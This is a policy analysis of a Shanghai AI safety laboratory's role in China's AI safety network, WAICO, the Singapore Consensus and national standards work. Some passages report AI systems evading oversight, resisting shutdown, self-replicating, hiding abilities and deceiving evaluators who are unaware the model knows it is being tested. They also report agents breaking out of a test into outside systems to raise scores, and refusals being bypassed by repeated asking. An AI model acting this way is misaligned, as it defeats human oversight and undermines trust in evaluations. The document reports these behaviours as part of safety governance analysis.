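I-AIIG named the laboratory as a member at the launch and, in July 2026, as one of the institutions that jointly initiated the association. Its 2025 list ends in "etc.", so there may be other members. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the association's website lists Zhou among its leaders, with Wei Kai of CAICT and Zeng Yi. The site gave ten of these leaders the title "expert" without explaining their roles, and the association had no known director. Zhou's listing is therefore a sign of standing but does not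 show that he has a management role.

The list omits both Zeng's Beijing institute and a similarly named Shanghai group founded in July 2024, although Zeng joined through the Academy of Sciences. The laboratory thus has a national position that the newer Shanghai group lacks.

### The Development and Safety plenary, July 2025

CnAISDA's first large public event was the three-hour plenary at WAIC on 26 July 2025. It was the first of the conference's leading forums to deal explicitly with safety, and CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences, carried it (*Live*, 2025). Participants included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Yao and David Patterson.

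Huo Fupeng, a planning official, told the audience that the association had government support. According to Concordia AI, he was the first official to confirm this in public. Fu had made the same claim in February, but after leaving the foreign ministry. A month before Huo spoke, Singer and colleagues had guessed that his employer, the National Development and Reform Commission, might be the department behind the association. His appearance makes this more likely but doesn't settle it, because supporting a network is a smaller commitment than supervising one.

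In the same speech, Huo praised the 45-degree law, which was valuable publicity for the laboratory because he was addressing a foreign audience at an event it did not organise. But he announced no requirement based on the law, and a planning agency can easily approve of a principle of balance because it does not oblige any company to slow down.

Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, gave the clearest warning, saying that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because CAICT has a role in setting standards, his views can influence Chinese rules more directly than a university professor's.

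The plenary also produced a new version of the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. The companies had promised, among other things, to maintain safety teams, test their models and protect data. The update added a promise to take part in international dialogue and broadened the existing promise on frontier research to include preventing risks in "frontier fields". It also dropped references to AI agents and to robots and other embodied systems.

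Sources differ on who signed the new text. Concordia AI reports that five more companies joined the original 17, whereas AI Frontiers notes that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was absent from the second round. Both can be true if the total of 22 counts every company that signed either version, in which case it overstates support for the new text.

These commitments would have been a natural place to use the laboratory's framework, but the association released them without thresholds. The laboratory presented its thresholds at another session the same day.

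### The closed-door dialogue, July 2026

On the evening of 18 July 2026, during the next WAIC, the association held a smaller meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) lists four co-hosts, which do not include the laboratory: the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies and three Tsinghua bodies (I-AIIG, the Center for International Security and Strategy, and Yao's computer science institute).

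More than 70 people attended the dialogue, including members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies in China. Because officials attended alongside scholars, the dialogue fits the usual idea of Track 1.5 quite well. The visitors' exact posts are not public, so it is unclear whether anyone from a foreign safety institute was there.

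Yao opened by dividing the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over systems that pursue long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He said countries would build trust through open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations. Xue then spoke about assessing national AI capability, Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the laboratory presented a Safety Capability Maturity Model.

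Maturity models normally grade how well an organisation manages something, from improvised practice to systematic control. If Xu's follows that pattern, it would complement the laboratory's risk framework, which grades AI models, because a company could have excellent procedures and a dangerous model, or the reverse.

The participants then discussed mutual recognition, under which one country accepts safety tests done in another, and the proper role of safety institutes. I-AIIG's report mentions no joint statement, agreed test or date for another meeting. The meeting's main published result is a list of subjects and speakers, which is less than the consensus that scientists at IDAIS signed in Shanghai a year earlier. A closed meeting can still be useful without a joint statement, especially to officials who could not have signed one.

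### The laboratory's place in the association

The association lets the laboratory meet foreign officials who might hesitate to approach a single Chinese developer, since a meeting with a national counterpart is easier to justify at home. Membership also gives the laboratory political weight. Singer and colleagues expect the association to have its real influence through its member institutions, whose standing rose with the launch. The association in turn needs members that test models, and the laboratory is one of only three that Singer and colleagues single out for this work.

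In return, the laboratory gives up some control and credit. It decides much of the programme at its own plenary, but Tsinghua is central at the association's events, where the laboratory gave one of the three talks in 2026. A foreign participant who heard about the maturity model that evening might well remember it as China's proposal. The laboratory's staff also speak there as part of a body that claims to represent the country, which leaves them less room to differ from official policy than they would have at a meeting of individual scientists.

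Membership carries a risk for the laboratory regardless of its own conduct. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying technology to listed institutions. Conversation is still allowed, but AI Frontiers predicts a chilling effect, and American institutes wary of BAAI may also be wary of a network that includes it.

Membership seems to have done little so far to weaken the laboratory's separate identity. The laboratory has published its framework and tests outside the association, and AI Frontiers singled it out when looking for signs of real safety work inside the association. The members keep their independence because the association does so little itself. If CnAISDA began to publish joint evaluations, the laboratory would have to decide whether to publish its best results there first.

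### Ties with foreign safety institutes

Neither I-AIIG's reports on the association's events nor the studies by Singer and colleagues, DigiChina and AI Frontiers mention a formal agreement between CnAISDA and a foreign safety institute. China did not join the international network of safety institutes when it was founded, although individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings in San Francisco.

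The most recent evidence also suggests that China has not joined the network, which has since changed its name to refer to the measurement and evaluation of advanced AI. After WAIC 2026, Sam Daws, an adviser to Oxford's AI governance initiative, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that there "should be scope" for China to take part in the network's meetings. He added that separate safety talks between China and Britain, and between China and the EU, could begin in the second half of 2026. He probably would not have put it that way if China had already joined or the talks were under way. This evidence is indirect, and a quiet working arrangement could still exist.

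Existing ties are with individual members of the association. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations. The laboratory needed no agreement to use the British institute's testing software, because the software is open to anyone.

Foreign institutes can also study Chinese models without Chinese partners. On 17 July 2026, the day before the association's dialogue, the British institute published tests of two open-weight Chinese models. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian think tank ASPI, reports that one matched the hacking ability of closed models released four months earlier, and that testers got past the other's refusals by asking again. A formal tie would add little to this kind of test, but it would matter for models whose weights are not public, for warnings about incidents and for mutual recognition,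 where each side has to trust the other's laboratories.

### The founding of WAICO

While the association remained without formal partners, China built a much larger body. Xi Jinping repeated Premier Li Qiang's proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in autumn 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The idea then received little mention for a while. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the head of the Chinese delegation promoted WAIC at the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi but did not mention the new organisation.

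Five months later, on 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO, headquartered in Shanghai, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian states as founders. These total 28, so the 29th is presumably China. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* names South Africa, Ethiopia, Kenya, Indonesia, Pakistan and Malaysia, and notes that no major Western democracy joined. Representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed later, on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds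 Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The founding agreement commits WAICO to AI that is beneficial, safe and fair, but it emphasises development. Li's original plan aimed to promote cooperation on innovation, narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate governance. ASPI argues that the absence of rich members gives China more power, since it can set the agenda of such an unequal group. Guterres welcomed the organisation and said that every nation needed a seat at the table.

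### Whether WAICO will displace the association

In September 2025, ten months before the signing, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the planned organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. It also predicted that the organisation would represent China and its allies abroad, including at the UN, while the internet regulator kept control of domestic rules.

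WAICO has member states, a treaty and the backing of the foreign ministry, while CnAISDA has a contact address at a university. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) presents the signing as a major outcome of the conference. Beijing is now more likely to refer a foreign minister with questions about AI to WAICO than to CnAISDA.

But the prediction's comparison of the new organisation with the British, French and American safety institutes is much weaker. Those institutes employ or draw on scientists who study models, whereas governments join WAICO to coordinate policy and get help with development. Of the ten founders of the institutes' network, AI Central names only Kenya among WAICO's founders. Britain and the United States are not members, so WAICO cannot be China's route to their institutes.

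Daws drew the same division in his interview, giving WAICO the work of helping developing countries and treating the institutes' network and bilateral talks as the places to discuss frontier safety. The association's plans fit this division. It held its dialogue two days after the WAICO signing, and I-AIIG promises in its report that CnAISDA will go on representing China in exchanges with safety institutes. This is only modest evidence that the association will last, because the organisers must have planned the evening well before the signing and had every reason to sound confident.

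WAICO will probably take over general diplomacy and leave the association with the narrower job of talking to technical institutes. This forecast would be wrong if WAICO set up its own safety centre, or if foreign institutes kept dealing with individual Chinese members and found no use for the network. The laboratory could take part in a WAICO centre only as an adviser or contractor, because only states can join WAICO, though being in the same city would help. If foreign institutes bypassed the association, the laboratory would lose less than the association, since the laboratory can already publish, test and receive visitors under its own name.

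## Taking part abroad in the Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has twice convened Chinese and American researchers to agree on what AI safety research should cover. Staff of the laboratory took part both times as guests, and staff of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) helped to write up the results.

The first meeting, on 26 April 2025, drew more than 100 people from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight scientists had drafted a text, which they and the participants revised over several rounds. Singapore published it on 8 May as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It divides research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release. It does not cover policy research. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor on the committee, told Euronews (2025)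 that the Paris summit that February had left "a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise.

A notice from Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI), *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), calls the consensus a "living document". Participants from 13 countries updated it at a second meeting, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, on 18 and 19 May 2026. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* gives the dates as 17 to 19 May, but the main conference opened on the 18th, so the 17th was probably a preliminary day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, adds a fourth area, societal resilience, on the grounds that a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. A companion report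 on AI agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks.

### The laboratory's people in each edition

Two people from the laboratory, Lu Chaochao and Jingren Wang, contributed to the Singapore Consensus in 2025, and Lu spoke on a panel. Nobody from the laboratory sat on the planning committee. Its two Chinese members, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, were both from Tsinghua, and six more people from Tsinghua contributed.

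In 2026 Zhou Bowen joined the 14-member steering committee, alongside Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Brian Tse. Four of his staff, Xu Jia, Shao Jing, Meng Ling Yu and Hu Xia, were contributors. Shao had led the laboratory's large-model safety team, and Xu presented the laboratory's maturity model to foreign officials in Shanghai two months later. With five names, the laboratory overtook Tsinghua, which had three. Neither Lu nor Wang appears in the 2026 edition, so the laboratory's participation does not seem to depend on one scientist's personal contacts.

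Zhou's seat gave him less power than its title suggests. The planning committee wrote the first draft in 2025, but in 2026 the steering committee received a draft for comment, as did all the participants. Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI were the lead writers. Two other people from Concordia AI worked in the secretariat alongside IMDA staff, so Concordia AI, the laboratory's partner, was more directly involved in the wording than the laboratory was. Zhou may have had more influence in private, but the published account of the process shows only that he had a chance to comment.

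### Contributing in an individual capacity

Both editions include the same disclaimer. Contributors express views "in their individual capacities", which do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations.

The disclaimer means that employers are not committed to what their staff helped to write. An employee's contribution does not oblige OpenAI to fund a line of research, and the participation of someone from its AI Security Institute does not bind the British government. Contributors can also support a priority that their employer neglects. The lists name people who contributed to the process, but being listed does not mean endorsing every sentence, and the 2026 writers admit that not all of them agree on how to rank the research.

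Readers can easily separate the views of a staff scientist such as Shao from those of the laboratory, but this is harder with Zhou because, as director, he largely decides the laboratory's position. If he thinks a research problem is urgent, readers will reasonably expect the laboratory to work on it.

The disclaimer probably matters more to Zhou in his dealings with the state that sponsors his institute. Because he wrote as an individual, he did not state a Chinese position or make a promise for the laboratory. Officials in Beijing can dismiss any passage they dislike as scientists' opinion, and foreign officials cannot hold China to the text. It is not known whether Zhou needed permission to join the committee.

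He attended the dialogues in Venice and Shanghai, but his name does not appear on the statement from either. The content of the texts explains the difference better than the disclaimer does, because signatories in Venice and Shanghai also gave their affiliations only as identification. The Shanghai signatories demanded mandatory evaluations and global red lines, which governments would have to impose. The Singapore Consensus recommends research and calls itself "not a policy document". The director of a state institute can support such a text without telling his own government what to do.

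### Thresholds, loss of control and open models

The Consensus is closest to the laboratory's risk framework on thresholds. The 2026 text describes them as "early warnings or red lines", much like the framework's yellow and red lines. It also calls for thresholds that show when a model's abilities are unacceptable "in a certain use case", which fits the laboratory's view that danger depends partly on where people use a model. It lists well-defined thresholds as an "area of mutual interest", meaning something that even competitors gain by sharing.

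The Singapore Consensus treats the choice of practical thresholds as an unsolved research problem, whereas the laboratory had published a set of thresholds a year earlier. The two positions are compatible if the laboratory's thresholds are provisional. Provisional thresholds may well be better than none, but foreign experts have not agreed that these are the right ones.

Much about the risk of biological weapons remains unsettled. In July 2025 the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the models it tested. The Singapore Consensus reports that several developers have since been unable to rule out a high risk of biological misuse. It recommends uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. These would give the laboratory's E-T-C analysis the baseline it lacks. The Singapore Consensus also points out that the worst behaviour testers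 find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. By this reasoning, the laboratory's finding that no model reached a red line is weaker than it sounds, because more skilled or persistent testers might have found worse behaviour.

On loss of control, the Singapore Consensus and the framework overlap considerably. The Consensus lists abilities that could undermine control, including evading oversight, persuasion, cyberattack and AI research, all of which have counterparts among the framework's seven areas. It cites experiments on self-replication and resistance to shutdown, which the laboratory has also studied. It treats these experiments as evidence about particular abilities and does not take them to show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

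But the writers also consider a gradual loss of control, in which AI systems slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. The framework would have trouble detecting this because it grades models one at a time, and the loss of control could happen without any single model crossing a line. Some models also now recognise when they are being tested, and a green result for deception is less reliable if the model knew it was in a test. The writers cite tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The model remarked so often that it was in a test that Apollo concluded its results could not be reliable evidence of alignment.

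The Singapore Consensus, to which people from the laboratory contributed, differs most from the laboratory's own framework on open-weight models. It estimates that these models are three to twelve months behind the best closed ones and notes that users can easily disable external safeguards such as content filters. Tse and colleagues argue that the yellow-zone tools in the laboratory's framework would fail for open models for the same reason.

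The writers think that filtering training data is currently the most durable safeguard. They cite an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which removing text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the material later than methods applied after training did. The best techniques for making a finished model "unlearn" something withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining. Concordia AI and Z.AI also recommend filtering in their companion to the framework. But Galeev worked on both texts and Casper commented on the companion, so the companion's recommendation is not independent confirmation.

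### Why Singapore can host both sides

Singapore has reasons to host these meetings that do not depend on China or the United States winning. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, said that her country could not outspend the largest investors in AI and would compete by offering an environment of trust. She called safety a vital part of Singapore's "value proposition". She also worried that countries were coming to depend on systems they could not fully inspect, supplied by a few companies and countries. Singapore therefore benefits if Chinese and American developers agree on how to test their models.

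The host's interests seem to have influenced the 2026 text, which argues several times that doubts about safety are holding back the adoption of AI. This was also one of Teo's themes. The scientists who met in Shanghai concentrated instead on deception and loss of control. Singapore is therefore not a neutral host, but companies in both China and the United States can easily accept its bias towards adoption.

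Meeting in a third country also means neither side is the other's guest. An American who speaks at WAIC takes part in an event that serves Beijing's diplomacy, and a Chinese scientist at an event run by the American government would face the same problem. A month after the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List, one of its researchers was a contributor in Singapore alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The listing probably made a neutral venue more attractive. The academy has no contributor in the 2026 edition, and the reasons are not public.

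Singaporean ministers make a similar case for starting with science. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that a lack of trust stood in the way of common safeguards, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*. He suggested that countries could cooperate on science first, such as comparable testing methods, even while they disagreed about how to govern AI. Three days earlier, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, had told a forum on Singapore-China ties that countries did not need identical rules, according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). He wanted agreement on a few practical matters, including evaluation and incident reporting.

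Governments are harder to bring together than scientists. On 21 September 2026, Singapore joined the EU and 19 other countries in a call, initiated by Finland and Norway, for control and international oversight of frontier AI. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that neither China nor the United States took part. Singapore did not initiate the call, so their absence is weak evidence about Singapore's skill as a host. It does show why it is useful for scientists to take part as individuals, since scientists from both countries had contributed to a shared text four months earlier without speaking for their governments.

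The contributor lists for 2025 and 2026 name nobody from the American federal government or a Chinese ministry, so Euronews probably overstated the attendees' rank when it reported that leaders from 11 countries, including the United States and China, attended in 2025. The 2026 list does include staff of government bodies in Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and India. It also includes two people from CAICT, the policy institute under China's industry ministry, so the Chinese state was somewhat closer to the discussion than the American one.

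### Singapore and Shanghai compared

The table compares the closed dialogue that the laboratory co-hosted in July 2025 with the second Singapore meeting.

| | Shanghai, July 2025 | Singapore, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | Safe AI Forum, with the Qi Zhi Institute and the laboratory | Singapore's government |
| Chinese participants named | 15 of 32 signatories | 14 of 94 contributors; 5 of 14 steering committee members |
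| The laboratory's part | Partner; two staff signed | Zhou on the steering committee; four contributors |
| Published result | Statement with three demands | Research agenda and a report on AI agents |

Chinese participants made up a much smaller share in Singapore than in Shanghai, but they came from a wider range of institutions. The 2025 list of contributors had no one from a Chinese AI company, while the 2026 list included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei. Including them is useful because companies would have to apply any thresholds the scientists agreed on. Shanghai, however, offered access to senior Chinese officials, which Singapore could not.

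The two documents are also meant for different readers. The Shanghai signatories told developers and governments what to do, while the Singapore Consensus recommends research topics to researchers and funders, ranging from images of child abuse to the monitoring of AI agents. People can easily agree on such a broad agenda because hardly anyone loses when others do more research. A Chinese and an American name on the Singapore list are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than the same two names under the Shanghai demands.

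The Singapore agenda is more useful to someone with a research budget, and Teo mentioned offers of funding for the projects in it. The Shanghai signatories asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, and the Singapore Consensus discusses hardware that could make this possible. A trusted chip could certify who is running what, and on how much computing power, without revealing the developer's secrets. Governments could then check one another's compliance with an agreement. Even if Chinese institutions agreed on the research, they might hesitate to rely on such chips, since American companies design most of the leading ones.

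## Chairing China's AI safety standards group

In March 2026, two months before the second Singapore meeting, Zhou Bowen became chair of the working group that drafts China's national standards on AI safety. The group belongs to TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Unlike statements from scientists' meetings, its standards can set requirements that companies must meet before selling AI products in China.

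### How a draft becomes a national standard

TC260 comes under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to the Carnegie Endowment. By April 2026 it had published over 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data and had more than 80 others in preparation, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). The report is by a standards expert in China whom the European Commission and other European bodies pay to follow Chinese standards.

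A standard starts as a proposal to one of the committee's working groups. If the proposal is approved, a company or institute leads a team that writes the text. The committee publishes the draft for comment, revises it and passes it to expert reviewers. The national standards authorities then approve it and give it a number. The prefix GB marks a mandatory standard and GB/T a voluntary one.

One of the new group's own projects shows how closely this process can follow the regulator. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, and the group began work on a mandatory standard to go with them. The standard covers data, content and risk management at basic and enhanced levels. Members disagreed over how to protect children and how users could delete what a chatbot remembers about them. The regulator issued its final rules in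 April 2026, so the drafters now have to revise the standard heavily to match. The group's leaders expect approval in April 2027.

Compliance with a voluntary standard can also become a practical condition of doing business. SESEC (2026) describes a common pattern in which an official institute runs pilot assessments against the standard, and large Chinese customers then start asking suppliers for the assessment. TC260 also issues practice guides, such as its draft guide to the safe use of OpenClaw agents. A guide can later become a standard, and one on household cameras has begun that process.

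The industry ministry also has an AI standards committee, which may compete with TC260. The ministry set it up in December 2024 with 41 members and a remit that includes model evaluation and risk management, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024). Zhou is vice chairman of an AI standards committee under the ministry, probably this one. His posts in both systems make him a useful contact for foreigners trying to work out which one matters more.

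### Zhou and his four vice-chairs

TC260 announced the AI group, known as WG9, on 20 March 2026. Until then a group on emerging technologies had handled AI safety along with subjects such as quantum computing. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* names Zhou as chair and four vice-chairs, all from state bodies:

- Zhang Zhen is from CNCERT, the national cyber emergency centre, which warns of attacks and software flaws and comes under the same regulator as TC260.
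- Wei Kai is from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, which also tests AI models against a safety benchmark of its own. China Daily (2025) describes him as head of its AI research institute.
- Sheng Xiaobao is from the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the ministry in charge of the police.
- Hou Yuanwei is from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which assesses the security of computer products and systems.

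TC260 has not explained why it chose Zhou. One plausible reason is that the vice-chairs' employers answer to different parts of the government, so choosing any of them as chair would have given one ministry the lead. The laboratory also builds large models, so its director can tell the others what a test can and cannot detect.

Some of these people had worked together before. According to Gao's *China Cyberspace Security Association establishes a special AI regulation committee*, the laboratory and CNCERT were both founding members of a 58-member committee on AI security governance. Zhou and Wei are both listed as leaders of CnAISDA. Zhou did not sign the Shanghai Consensus, but Wei, a vice-chair of the standards group, did, publicly asking for mandatory evaluations and global red lines.

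### Mutual recognition of one test

The group first met on 31 March 2026 in Zhuhai, in southern China, where Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring how countries could recognise one another's evaluation results. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which WAIC released in July 2025, had already proposed shared platforms for mutually recognised safety tests. Governments have similar arrangements for some goods, under which a product that passes inspection in one country does not need the same inspection in another.

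AI makes this harder. Suppose the laboratory runs its benchmark of 32 hacking exercises on a Chinese open-weight model, finds that the model solves 16, and asks the British AI Security Institute to accept the result.

The British institute would first need to know what the exercises were. If the laboratory published them, developers could train on them, which would make later scores much less meaningful. Some of the exercises might also help real attackers. If the laboratory kept them secret, the institute would have to accept the scores without knowing what they measured. The two could publish a few sample exercises and exchange the rest in confidence, though that would require some existing trust.

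Scoring can change the result even when the exercises are identical. If a model solves an exercise in one attempt out of five, a tester who allows a single attempt will usually record a failure, while a tester who allows ten independent attempts and counts any success will record a pass about 89% of the time, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.8 to the power of 10, or roughly 11%. The time limit and the tools the model can use can also change the result. With only 32 exercises, chance also has a large effect on the total. A score of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the British could not tell whether the model was above or below a threshold of 60%.

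Another concern is that the tester is a state-backed institute that competes with the developers it tests. An accreditation body could inspect its methods, and British observers could watch a test or repeat a sample of the exercises. China's system for checking testers is still developing. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies on a combination of company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the regulator, admits that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Foreign institutes can hardly recognise Chinese tests in these areas until China runs them regularly.

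The weights in this example are public, so the British institute can download the model and run the test itself, and recognition would only save it time. Testing a closed model requires the developer's cooperation, ideally including access to a version without its usual safeguards, and some proof that the tested version is the one on sale. If the developer refuses access, a foreign institute has to rely on detailed records of the test. Recognition would therefore be most valuable for closed models, but also hardest to arrange. It would also be lopsided, because the leading American developers keep their weights private and Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access from China, while Chinese developers often publish their weights.

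The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* interviews Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, about what inspectors can see in China. Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms when a company offers a service to the public, but no rule gives an independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory while it develops a model. So a foreign institute could not rely on a Chinese third party to have monitored a closed model's training.

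Governments could accept a score without accepting another country's conclusions from it. Britain might agree that the model solved 16 exercises and still call it dangerous, even if the laboratory puts it in the green zone. This narrower form of recognition would commit governments to much less, because each would still set its own thresholds. Both institutes could sensibly begin by testing the same open model separately and comparing their records.

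Even this would need political permission, which is hard to get in Washington. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of Chinese commitments on AI that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). That is a reason not to rely on promises, but joint tests are one of the few ways to check claims about a model. They would not meet his wider objection, since testing one model cannot show that a country isn't hiding a more dangerous one. On 19 November Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). For Beijing, recognition must also be mutual. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that China wants an equal say when countries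 set AI standards.

### The group's work in 2026

At the Zhuhai meeting the group discussed eight new proposals, five standards already under way and two projects to translate standards into foreign languages. TC260's priorities for the year, published on 4 April, were risk grading for AI applications, assessment of the maturity of organisations' safety capabilities, companion chatbots, agents, guardrails, and protection of data and personal information.

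None of these is about biological weapons or large-scale manipulation, which are among the dangers in the laboratory's risk framework. Zhou had asked the group to anticipate frontier risks, but it spent most of its first year on products that people already use. That is understandable, since a standard needs an agreed test and there are few for frontier risks.

The two concerns overlap in AI agents. The Cyberspace Administration proposed a mandatory standard for agent applications, and the state-owned operator China Mobile leads the drafting. The draft covers human approval for high-risk actions, records of what the agent did, and emergency shutdown. SESEC reports objections that "intelligent agent" has no clear definition and that the technology may be too immature for binding rules. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says the standard would be the first of its kind in the world, according to The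 Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

The priority on maturity may be linked to the laboratory. Xu Jia showed foreign officials the laboratory's maturity model in July, three months after TC260 listed the subject. The laboratory may have been developing the model for the standard, or it may have been presenting its own work on a subject the committee had already chosen. Either way, the officials probably got an early look at an idea that could become part of a Chinese standard.

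The group met again in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, when more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The growth in numbers suggests interest, but the agent standard was still being drafted in September, and the companion standard is not due until 2027. In April, Concordia AI was also waiting for the group to update TC260's January 2025 plan for future AI safety standards. It considered the update the best early sign of what the group intended.

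### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance, not law, on 14 September 2026. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, compares it to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. The TC260 framework covers every kind of AI risk, while the laboratory's framework covers only severe ones.

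The two overlap most on loss of control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of models that deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions, and of AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or manage. It calls for early-warning and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. It also acknowledges that users can remove the safety mechanisms of open-source models and that developers cannot repair every copy. Tse and colleagues identified this as the main weakness of the laboratory's yellow zone.

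| | The laboratory's framework, version 2.0 | TC260's framework, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Severe risks from general-purpose models | All AI risks, including privacy, bias and supply chains |
| Basis for grading | Deployment environment, threat source, enabling capability | Application scenario, level of intelligence, scale of use |
| Grades | Three zones | Five levels |
| Status | Voluntary guideline | Official guidance |

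The two grading methods are similar. "Application scenario" is close to the laboratory's deployment environment, and "level of intelligence" to its enabling capability. TC260's list has no equivalent of the threat source, meaning who or what would cause the harm. It includes scale of use, which the laboratory's three terms omit even though a flaw in a service with a hundred million users is plainly worse than the same flaw in a small one. The count of five levels comes from a commentary in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site.

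The dates suggest that many of the ideas Zhou shares with the official text did not come from him. In September 2024, ten months before the laboratory published its framework, version 1.0 already raised the possibility of AI escaping human control, according to Geopolitechs. The examples in version 3.0 come from industry reports of real models. One, about models that broke out of a test and entered outside systems to improve their scores, closely matches the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. The drafters did not need the laboratory's help to learn of that intrusion.

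The laboratory's framework more plausibly influenced the grading of risks, which TC260 began to explore in version 2.0, two months after the framework appeared. But sorting risks into levels is common practice, and TC260 did not adopt the framework's colours or its threat source. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two of the bodies that worked on version 3.0, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the regulator, and describes the others only as institutes and companies. The laboratory may have been one of them. It probably made some contribution, given Zhou's post, but the overlap in content does not establish this.

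Parts of version 3.0 would make an awkward basis for a shared text with Americans. It lists export controls by "certain countries", which cut off chips and software, as a safety risk of AI itself. The Foreign Ministry cited the technical guide the day after its release, in reply to a question about warnings from the American AI industry, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

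### A way into Chinese standards, or an arm of the regulator

Foreign partners have some reason to welcome Zhou's post, because they already know him from Venice, Shanghai and Singapore and he can now raise points with the Chinese experts who draft the rules. The group had 89 member organisations by its first meeting, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. The translation projects should help outsiders read the results.

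However, members must be legal entities registered in China and must accept TC260's rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened solicitation on membership* (2026). Siemens can join through its Chinese company, but a British safety institute or an Oxford research group cannot. The foreign members are mostly there to sell products, and are likely to worry more about the cost of compliance than about the loss of control over AI that concerns Zhou's scientific contacts. Those contacts can comment on public drafts or speak to him privately, but they cannot vote.

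International alignment is also not mainly Zhou's job. In the same week, TC260 created a separate study group under Lin Ning of the China Electronics Standardization Institute to compare Chinese and foreign standards and promote Chinese proposals abroad. Version 3.0 names WAICO, to which neither the United States nor Britain belongs, as a platform for aligning technical standards between countries. Zhou can argue for mutual recognition, but others would have to negotiate it.

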